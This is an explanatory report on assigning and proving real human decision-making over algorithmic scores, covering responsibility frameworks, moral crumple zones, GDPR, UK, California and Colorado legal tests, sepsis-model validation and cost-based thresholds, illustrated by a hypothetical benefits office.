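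RAPID, a framework from the consultancy Bain & Company, assigns roles specifically for decisions. The roles are recommend, agree, perform, input and decide, and only one person should hold the decide role for each decision. In the benefits office, the model recommends, the reviewer decides and the payments team performs. This makes clear who has the final say but doesn't ensure that they read the case. The doctors who signed Cigna's refusals would also hold the decide role, however little time they spent on each one.

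Neither chart shows what happens if the named person does nothing. For that, an organisation can use the ten levels of automation described by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The scale runs from a computer that gives no help to one that acts alone and ignores people. Three levels in the middle matter most here:

- At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves it.
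- At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion, then acts.
- At level 7, it acts first and then informs the person.

The reviewer's screen could look much the same at all three levels. But if the reviewer never opens the claim, the claimant keeps her money at level 5 and loses it at levels 6 and 7.

Parasuraman and colleagues apply the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An office can therefore automate nearly all of the analysis and still require a person's approval before a payment is stopped. The scale doesn't specify who gives that approval or how carefully they check, so a reviewer who reads the payslips and one who approves everything are both working at level 5.

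Before naming who decides, an organization can use the matrix in MIT CISR's briefing to judge how much human involvement a decision needs. The matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly data determine the answer) and risk (the consequences of a mistake).

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate and monitor | Consequential: automate within limits, with people handling exceptions |
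| High ambiguity | Exploratory: let people experiment with AI | Strategic: people lead, with AI in support |

Benefit suspensions can fall into more than one cell. Comparing declared wages with payslips is fairly unambiguous, but deciding whether two people live as a couple is often ambiguous, and one model might flag both kinds of case. The definition of risk is a bigger problem. MIT CISR describes high-risk decisions as those with significant financial, operational or reputational impact. An organisation that counted only its own losses could class a suspension as low-risk even if it left the claimant unable to pay her rent. The office should also rate the risk to the claimant.

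The matrix draws on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, and the briefing reports no test of whether companies that use it make fewer mistakes. One NZ, a telecommunications company in New Zealand, has a simple rule that any deployer could copy: every AI agent it deploys must have a named business owner who answers for its results. MIT CISR reports that the chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance specialist in the AI team looked after it day to day.

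The frameworks work best together. The benefits office could use the matrix to decide how much human involvement each kind of flag needs, then name one decider for every case decision, threshold, default and time limit. It should write the level of automation next to each name, so that everyone knows what happens if that person does not act. A RACI chart is enough for maintenance.

### The roles in the benefits office

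The benefits office might assign its roles as follows.

| Role | Post | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding cases | Claims reviewer | Confirms the suspension, refuses it or asks for payslips. Payment continues until she acts |
| Setting the threshold | Head of claims | Sets the threshold, the default for unread flags and the time limits |
| Maintaining the system | Data manager | Corrects data and updates the model, after telling the head of claims how the number of flags will change |
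| Stopping the system | Duty manager | Halts all new suspensions immediately, without asking anyone |
| Hearing appeals | Appeals officer outside the claims team | Considers new evidence and restores payment the same day |

These assignments put the office at level 5, so the 667 unread flags no longer hold up payments. The head of claims is now responsible for the cost of that default, €560,000 in faulty claims. Reviewing the flagged claims in full would take another 500 hours and cost about €27,000. Before anyone was responsible for the default, nobody had reason to compare the two figures, but the head of claims now has to approve one of them.

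### How naming goes wrong

Suppose the office instead has a nine-member oversight board set the threshold. Every quarter the board reviews the false positives, requests further analysis and notes the report. The threshold stays the same, though no member chose it and none has the authority to change it alone. A board can hold a decision right only if it has a rule for reaching a decision and someone who must carry it out.

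A decision also needs a record of its reasons. At the municipality that Brännström and colleagues studied, the shortlist meeting left only personal notes and rough scores, and the HR manager could not reconstruct from them how the meeting had reached a decision. This was before any AI was involved. The municipality introduced new logging after the assessment.

A named person may also lack the authority to change anything. *From Tool to Agent* calls this accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers answer for outcomes that a system now controls. Two of the bank managers interviewed described customers whose bankruptcies had followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. The managers thought the lending system had missed this context, but it gave them few ways to record an exception or change the recommendation. The study covers only 16 workers, five of them in finance,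 so it cannot show how common the problem is. Before launch, a deployer can have the named person reverse a recommendation in a trial run and check whether the reversal takes effect.

Sometimes the missing decision-maker is outside the organisation. If the benefits office's 1,000 flags come from the developer's default threshold, the developer has in effect decided how many claims will go without a full review. It did not know about the 250 hours or the €2,000 cost of a wrongful suspension.

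Developers can set much more than the threshold. In the hiring tool, a template determines which questions candidates answer, which scoring models run and how the scores combine. The developer and the municipality write the template together, but the municipality still needs someone with the right to reject the developer's proposals.

### The moral crumple zone

The named person may also be a junior employee who had little control over the outcome but takes the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares people in this position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, by putting the blame on the nearest human operator. Elish is writing about public blame rather than legal liability.

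During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level, and they had to infer it from a misleading reading.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking did not work while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver.

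Elish's account of Air France Flight 447 explains how blame can end up with the operator even when nobody intends it. The plane crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Under the certification rules, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The handover did not count as a malfunction, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could have failed.

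The same reasoning could apply in the benefits office, where the model is performing as expected when 720 of its 1,000 flags are wrong. Every wrongful suspension would then formally count as the reviewer's mistake, including in cases she had no time to examine.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident, before the causes are known. If she is right, an organisation that has already recorded who set the threshold and who chose the default can more easily resist blaming the reviewer.

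Elish chose famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they do not show how common the pattern is. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to current AI, using the example of a nurse who checks a medical chatbot's recommendations. When the chatbot recommends a medicine that the patient should not take, the nurse is blamed for not catching the mistake.

### Experiments on responsibility

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested how people divide responsibility between a person and an AI. In four online experiments, 1,801 participants read about a bank employee whose two-member team had made a mistake with loans. The employee's teammate was either an AI system or another person, and nothing in the story showed which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated the employee's responsibility from 0 to 100, either imagining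 themselves as the employee or judging as observers.

| Mistake | Participant's viewpoint | AI teammate | Human teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (first experiment) | Employee | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified financial information | Observer | about 65 | 51.4 |
| Filing error | Observer | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans too large to repay | Employee | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | Observer | 64.1 | 55.1 |
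| Discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | Employee | 55.6 | 45.3 |

In every comparison, participants assigned the employee more responsibility when the teammate was an AI than when it was human, by 7 to 14 points. The effect was about as large for a filing error as for falsified financial information. Nyilasy and colleagues explain it partly by perceived autonomy. Participants thought the AI had less freedom to act than a human colleague, so they expected the employee to have exercised the judgement. Perceived autonomy statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect in the experiment that measured it.

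The rating scale let participants divide responsibility only between the two team members, with no option to assign any to the bank, the manager who set up the team or the AI's developer. The experiments therefore show that participants gave an AI a smaller share of the blame than they gave a human colleague, but not that employees take blame that would otherwise fall on the organisation. All the stories were about bank lending, and the researchers did not preregister the studies.

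The results are compatible with the jury studies in which agreeing with an AI sometimes protected a doctor. A reviewer may receive less blame for following an AI's output than for overriding it, but more than for following the same advice from a colleague.

How responsible a person feels seems to depend on having a real choice. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system had blocked up to five of the actions as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or only one. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

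Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also made better decisions in the first nine emergencies, because the AI had left them only the correct action. Neither responsibility nor decision quality differed significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. This suggests that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains.

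Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice and warn designers against using such options to make oversight look real. Their participants were not professional overseers and nothing real was at stake, so the feeling may be stronger or weaker at work.

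If a reviewer's only practical option is "suspend", she could therefore feel little responsibility for a wrongful suspension, while outsiders who assume she could have refused hold her responsible. A working "ask for payslips" button would give her a real choice. Nyilasy and colleagues also recommend making clear who can override the system, how staff escalate doubts and which recommendations are mandatory, so that responsibility matches actual control.

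## How the law tests whether a person really decided

An organisation that has named a decision-maker may still have to prove that this person really makes the decisions. Several laws now set tests for this, and none gives much weight to a job title or a signature. The tests differ in what a deployer must show and in what happens if it can't. In the European Union, a decision that no person really made may be unlawful, while in Colorado the deployer mainly owes the person affected an explanation and a chance of review.

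### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Such a decision is lawful only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must be able to have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

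The leading case on Article 22 concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA outlined its method and told her that her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). It refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them, calling them trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

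The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's highest court whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and all sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score is too low.

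The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. OQ could not have demanded an explanation of the scoring from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. The bank generally could not have explained it either, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Companies could have avoided Article 22 by having one company produce the score and another act on it.

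After this judgment, a deployer needs to know how often an output settles the outcome, and an overall rate can mislead. Suppose the benefits office suspends payment on every flagged claim that nobody reviews. Its reviewers examine 333 of 1,000 flags in full and, if they make no mistakes, confirm 93 suspensions and refuse 240. With the 667 unreviewed claims, that makes 760 suspensions, a rate of 76%. The flag leads to a suspension every time for two-thirds of the flagged claimants, but the office might still conclude that its staff decide, because 76% is some way from "almost all". It should therefore calculate the rate separately for reviewed and unreviewed claims.

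### What "draws strongly" leaves open

One objection to the judgment is that it makes a score's status depend on what somebody else does with it. As Verfassungsblog points out, the same score could be a decision when one bank relies on it alone and information when another bank weighs it with other evidence. The scoring company must tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, but at that point it can't know how every bank, employer or insurer that buys the score will use it. One solution would be to treat every credit agency's score as a decision. US law already requires credit agencies to disclose scores to consumers, however lenders use them.

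Until then, a scoring company has good reason to ask its customers how they use its scores, and to put the answer in the contract. A customer that starts to reject everyone below a cut-off may change the scoring company's legal position as well as its own.

Refusal rates are also weaker evidence than they look, because a reviewer can agree with a system without being influenced by it. Suppose each answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and the reviewer never sees the system's output. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 82% of cases. If each is right 99% of the time, they will agree in 98%. The Court did not have to deal with this problem, because the Wiesbaden court had already found that low scores led to refusals.

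A deployer whose reviewers nearly always agree with the system's output needs other evidence that they examined the cases. It is up to the organisation to produce that evidence, because the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

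The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. It went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022, while *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) gives 2020 to 2022. Some drivers had lost access because they were suspected of taking unnecessary detours to raise their fares. A person looking at the route might have found a closed road.

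The AP's finding covers temporary deactivations, which is its most useful part for deployers. A blocked driver earns nothing through Uber during the block, even if Uber later lifts it. By the same reasoning, a benefits office that stops payment at once and reviews the claim a week later has already made an automated decision, and the review can only shorten its effect.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it strongly disagreed with the decision. It told reporters that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that automated systems alone no longer deactivate accounts permanently. That last assurance doesn't cover temporary deactivations, so it's unclear whether a person reviews those before they start. However, the European Data Protection Board says Uber has now stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court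 had given a final ruling.

### The British test and the duty to inquire

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

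Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Deployers may now make most other automated decisions if they provide the safeguards in Article 22C, which include human intervention on request. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. A British deployer whose decisions lack that involvement has therefore often not broken the law, but it will if it mistakenly believes that a person decided and leaves out the safeguards.

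The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles in March 2026. Under the draft, a reviewer should understand the output, consider other relevant information and be able to change the result. The manager who only glanced at red-scored candidates did not meet that standard.

Public bodies in England also have an older duty, separate from data protection law. In the Tameside case of 1976, about a minister's power to overrule a council on its schools, the House of Lords held that an official must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. In the benefits office, 72% of flags were wrong. An official who stops someone's benefit because of a flag, without asking how often flags are wrong, has arguably not taken reasonable steps.

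Under the Tameside duty, courts let public bodies judge how much inquiry is enough, and step in only if no reasonable body could have been satisfied with what it knew. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the police had breached a related duty, their equality duty, because they had never checked whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept the details confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their own duty.

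Meaningful involvement under Article 22A depends on what the reviewer did in each case, whereas these duties concern the system's reliability, which a public body can investigate once before using the system and again when it changes. A reviewer could read every payslip and satisfy Article 22A even if her office did not know how often the system's flags were wrong.

### California's three-part test

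New regulations under California's consumer privacy law take effect on 1 January 2027. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, they apply when a business uses technology to "substantially replace" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, hiring and healthcare. A business does this if it uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a reviewer who meets three conditions:

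- She knows how to interpret and use the output.
- She reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

All three conditions must hold, and the cases described earlier fail on different ones. Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve a claim and presumably knew what a mismatch between treatment and diagnosis meant. But if they spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal, they can't have analysed anything. The bank managers had done the analysis, because they saw that a customer's bankruptcy had followed a natural disaster, but they had little power to change the recommendation.

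A business that meets the test avoids the regulations for that decision. This gives it a strong incentive to judge its own reviews generously, since it is the first to decide whether they qualify. The regulations also don't cover smaller companies, insurance or public benefits. California's test would therefore not apply to the benefits office, but its three conditions are still a useful check on the office's reviews.

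### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies even when a person has made the decision. It covers any automated output that "materially influences" an important decision about someone. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Clerical uses don't count. The law also covers public benefits and, unlike California's regulations, has no minimum company size.

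It also has exceptions that would matter to the benefits office. One is for activities related to fraud-prevention technology, so the office would have to determine whether its model detects fraud or mistakes such as wages reported late. Another is for routine administrative routing that does not materially influence eligibility. To qualify for this exception, the British Home Office, which said its visa tool only allocated applications, would have had to show that closer scrutiny did not lead to more refusals.

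The act leaves open how to tell whether an output influenced a decision, and the state's attorney general has written rules to fill the gap. The draft of August 2026 offered two standards. Under both, certain facts created a presumption of influence, which a deployer could rebut with evidence. They differed mainly in how hard the presumption was to rebut, and Standard 2 looked easier for deployers to satisfy, according to Byte Back (2026), a blog on data privacy law. The revised draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2.

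The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text, which presumes that a system's output influenced a decision if the output is a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". So if a recruiter sees a candidate's score before choosing, the law starts from the assumption that the score influenced the choice.

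Commercial hiring software will often meet this description. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*, the presumption in the August draft fitted most tools for screening applicants, ranking CVs and scoring structured interviews.

To rebut the presumption, an employer needs evidence about the person who decided and how they did it. According to Staney, the rules list the following:

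- The person independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to conduct their own review.
- They had expertise in the subject.
- The employer made a decision that was not consistent with the output.

Colorado's list includes time, which California's three conditions do not. A claim that a human made the final call is not enough by itself. The benefits office gives its reviewers 15 minutes per flag for a review that takes 45, so its own staffing figures would be evidence against it.

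Evidence that a person disagreed with the system's output is useful but easy to misuse. An employer could tell its staff to overrule the system now and then to have something to show a regulator. As the earlier example of random overrides showed, this makes decisions worse without making them more thoughtful. Disagreement is better evidence if the record also shows which fact led to it.

The presumption, as Staney quotes it, does not cover an output that nobody reviewed. That gap should not help a deployer much, because a system that rejects candidates by itself plainly affects the outcome, so the act's own definition covers it without the presumption.

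An employer that loses the argument about influence must notify the people affected and offer those it turned down a way to correct their data and ask for a human review. Losing does not mean that the employer has discriminated or that its decision is void. The act sets a stricter standard for the human review than for the original decision. The reviewer must have training, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output and "not default to the system output".

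Both the act and the rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but their enforcement is uncertain. As of early December, the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, according to Staney. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the AI company xAI sued in April over the law that this act replaced, and that enforcement is suspended. Staney adds that a court order keeps it suspended until two weeks after the judge rules. A deployer that waits for the ruling may therefore have only two weeks to prepare. Only the attorney general will be able to enforce the act, and deployers will have 60 days to correct a violation.

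### Objections to Colorado's rule

Business groups say that the rule covers too many decisions. The US Chamber of Commerce makes the most detailed case in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter about the October draft. That draft presumed that a system had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen its output and the outcome was consistent with it. The Chamber argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the system on independent grounds would trigger the presumption. It says the rule would therefore penalise accurate systems and weaken the incentive to have human review at all.

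The point about correlation is sound, for the same reason that refusal rates prove little about independence. The attorney general seems to have accepted it. The adopted presumption, as Staney quotes it, does not mention agreement with the output, and disagreement now counts as evidence for rebuttal. But this change broadens the presumption, which now also covers a reviewer who saw the score and went against it. The Chamber had wanted to replace the trigger with questions about the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independence.

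The argument about incentives is weaker. A deployer with no human review can't rebut anything, so it still benefits from review as long as it keeps evidence of it. Putting the burden on the deployer is also practical, because the deployer has the reviewer's notes, the log of what she opened and the staffing figures, while a rejected candidate has only a rejection letter.

The Chamber also objects to the rules on the later human review. It says the act requires only a trained person with authority to override the decision. That leaves out half of the definition, which also requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output.

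Other industry groups object to the scope. The tech industry association CCIA (2026) complains that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's, so a company operating in both states must run two tests. SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, wants the state to recognise that automatically sorting cases for human review does not influence a decision. That is reasonable if every case then gets the same review, but not in the benefits office, where sorting determines which 1,000 claims might get a review and which 19,000 the office pays without anyone looking at them.

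The Chamber would also exempt fixed cut-offs, such as an income limit, because a tool that applies one has no discretion of its own. The tool does lack discretion, which is the previous section's reason for treating whoever set the cut-off as the decision-maker. But that doesn't mean the person rejected should get no explanation.

Consumer groups have the opposite worry, that deployers could use some of the provisions in the proposed rules to evade responsibility. The US privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly gave this warning, though they called the rules a positive step.

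The rebuttal could let employers evade the rule. An employer that believes its evidence rebuts the presumption will conclude that the act doesn't apply and will not notify the candidates it rejects. Without notice, those candidates will have no reason to complain, and the attorney general may never see the evidence. The employer bears the burden of proof, but that matters only if somebody asks for the proof. Requiring employers to file a short statement whenever they rely on a rebuttal would make the rule harder to evade.

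### Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's AI Act imposes duties however much a person contributes to the decision. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions to grant, reduce or revoke public benefits. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

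A deployer can largely meet these duties before the first case arrives, by choosing the right people and training them. This makes compliance easier to check than what happens in each review, but it is weaker evidence that a person really decided. The Pakistani trial showed that flawed advice can still mislead trained physicians.

The act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and benefits. Deployers therefore need to check which timetable is in force.

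### One hiring manager under each test

Suppose a manager receives a score for each candidate, but also reads every candidate's work samples and interviews them all before she chooses. Colorado's rules contain almost exactly this example, and the other laws would treat her differently.

| Law | Does it treat her decision as automated or covered? | What the employer must be able to show |
|---|---|---|
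| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably not, unless low scores still lead to rejection in almost all cases | That she does not draw so strongly on the score that it settles the outcome |
| UK, Article 22A | Probably not | That her involvement was meaningful |
| California | No, if she meets all three conditions | That she can interpret the score, analysed it with the other information and could depart from it |
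| Colorado | Presumed yes, but the employer can probably rebut this | Evidence of her own review, including enough time for it |
| EU AI Act | Yes, because hiring is a high-risk use | That she has the competence, training and authority to oversee the system |

California and Colorado start from opposite assumptions, but a careful employer could fall outside both laws. It needs better records for Colorado, where the manager in the example can probably rebut the presumption if she can provide evidence of her review. An employer that kept no notes of the interviews might fall outside California's rules but inside Colorado's, even though its manager did the same work in both states.

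The two states' laws can also conflict in the opposite direction. Suppose nobody has told the manager what the score measures. She glances at it, finds it puzzling and relies on her interviews. In Colorado she has strong evidence for a rebuttal because she is an experienced recruiter who studied plenty of other information. In California she fails the first condition because she doesn't know how to interpret the output. Under a literal reading of the test, there was therefore no human involvement, even though she interviewed every candidate. The employer's best reply would be that it did not use the score to make the decision.

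California's test requires the reviewer to engage with the output, while Colorado's rebuttal depends on what the reviewer did apart from it. An employer that operates in both states must therefore train its managers to read the score and must also keep evidence that they looked beyond it.

Suppose the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list. Her authority and job title are unchanged, but the employer loses its rebuttal in Colorado. It also fails California's second condition, because she analysed nothing besides the list. Under the GDPR and the British rules, the hire is unlikely to count as her own decision.

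Finally, suppose she does everything properly but sees only the candidates above a cut-off, as with the municipality's hiring tool. Her choice among them is a human decision under most of these tests, but the rejections below the cut-off are automated. The employer should therefore apply each test separately to the people it rejected at each stage.

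## Setting how far an output may be trusted

The legal test is whether a person really decided, but the law mostly leaves the deployer to work out how much weight a score deserves. The deployer can set this out in a written permission that names a decision, a population and a period, and states whether the output may inform, recommend or act. An output informs if the reviewer sees only a score, and recommends if the screen also proposes an action. It acts if something happens to the claim before anyone examines it. The benefits office might write: "Until 30 June 2027, the score may recommend asking for payslips on claims from people in paid work. It may not suspend a payment."

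Informing and recommending need separate permissions because a recommendation has an effect of its own. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision 30–40% more common. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. Presumably, releasing someone is safer for the judge if the file contains a recommendation to do so.

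Paying a claim that the system didn't flag and nobody read counts as acting on the system's output, so the permission also has to cover the 19,000 such payments the benefits office makes each year.

### Testing the system on local cases

How far a system may be trusted should depend on how well it performs on the deployer's own cases, because results from elsewhere can be a poor guide. A well-known example is the sepsis model that Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released in 2018. The model scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

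Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen one who does not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. The researchers found 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere ranged from 0.47, slightly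 worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic disputed the Michigan study, but the two sides had identified sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he considers the billing codes it used to identify sepsis too imprecise to be useful to patients or hospitals.

A deployer therefore has to define the outcome before it starts testing. Suppose the benefits office counted a claim as faulty whenever a reviewer suspended it. If reviewers suspended every flagged claim without reading it, all 1,000 flags would count as correct, even though 720 of the claims were sound.

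In 2022, Epic released a second version of its model, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site.

Local testing mattered even though all four sites had adjusted the model to their own patients. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set its threshold at 37. Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. When each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, depending on the site.

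The study also shows why a permission has to specify the decision and the population. At Michigan, staff would have to evaluate 69 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within four hours, but only eight to find one who developed it during the stay. The same alert could justify adding a patient to a watchlist without justifying an emergency response. The model is also unreliable in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues had to exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases for that reason, so a permission based on their results should exclude such patients too.

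Testing a system that is already in use is also difficult because its alerts can affect the outcome being measured. The definition of sepsis in the study depended partly on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics and cultures, which an alert might prompt them to do. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which makes a large distortion less likely. The benefits office can avoid this problem by first running its model without showing reviewers the scores. It also has to review a random sample of unflagged claims, because otherwise it would never discover the 120 faulty ones.

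### Calibration, overall and by group

AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a claim scored at 20% would then have a 40% chance of being faulty. An office that compares scores with costs therefore also needs to check calibration. *Man and Machine*, a review of risk scores in criminal courts (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports that very few validation studies do so.

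Scores can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated within groups. Suppose 600 of the benefits office's 1,000 flags concern people with regular hours and 400 concern people with irregular hours, and scores average 28% in both groups. If 240 of the claims from people with regular hours (40%) and 40 of those from people with irregular hours (10%) are faulty, the total is 280, so the overall average is right. But for people with irregular hours, suspending a flagged claim unread costs €1,800 on average and paying it costs €300, while for people with regular hours both cost €1,200.

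Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's AUROC and typical scores by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those associated with each group's rate of sepsis. This comparison does not directly test whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

If two groups have different rates of faulty claims, an imperfect model cannot make its flags equally reliable for both and also give both the same false positive and false negative rates. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that studies of criminal risk scores usually report the first kind of fairness, so a tool that passes that test might fail the second. The permission should state which kind the office tested and why.

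These checks need more cases than an office might expect. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of the claims in a category are sound, the office would have to examine 149 of them and find none sound. To show that fewer than 1.33% of unflagged claims are faulty, it would have to examine 224 and find no faults. Even though the true fault rate is only 0.63%, a sample of 224 would be free of faults only about one time in four, so the office needs a larger sample that allows for a few faults.

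### From costs to a threshold

Once the scores are calibrated, the office can compare them with the costs of error. Let p be the probability that a claim is faulty, C_FP the cost of a false positive (here a wrongful suspension) and C_FN the cost of a false negative (paying a faulty claim). Suppose for now that nobody can review the claim. As with the donated kidneys, the threshold p* is the probability at which the two choices, here suspending and paying, have the same expected cost:

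(1 − p*) × C_FP = p* × C_FN

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In the benefits office, p* is 2,000/5,000, or 40%. An average flag has only a 28% chance of being right, so suspending the claim without review costs more than paying it (€1,440 against €840). If the office has to treat all its flagged claims alike and cannot review any, it should pay them, contrary to the model's recommendation.

The formula takes scores as given, so it can't correct for a badly calibrated model. It also assumes that the costs are the same for every claim, though a suspension that a claimant with savings could survive might leave another unable to pay her rent.

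### Three bands

An accurate review costs €40 and prevents both kinds of error, so for an average flag it is far cheaper than either suspending or paying unread. It isn't worth €40 for every claim, though. Let r be the cost of a review:

- Paying unread is cheaper than reviewing when p is below r/C_FN, the break-even rate of about 1.3% calculated earlier.
- Suspending unread is cheaper than reviewing when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than r, so when p is above 1 − r/C_FP. That is 1 − 40/2,000, or 98%.

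The office should therefore pay claims below about 1.3% without review, review those between 1.3% and 98%, and consider suspending without review only above 98%. Almost any plausible flag falls in the middle band, so the screen should recommend a review rather than a suspension. If reviewers made mistakes, a review would be worth less and the middle band would be narrower.

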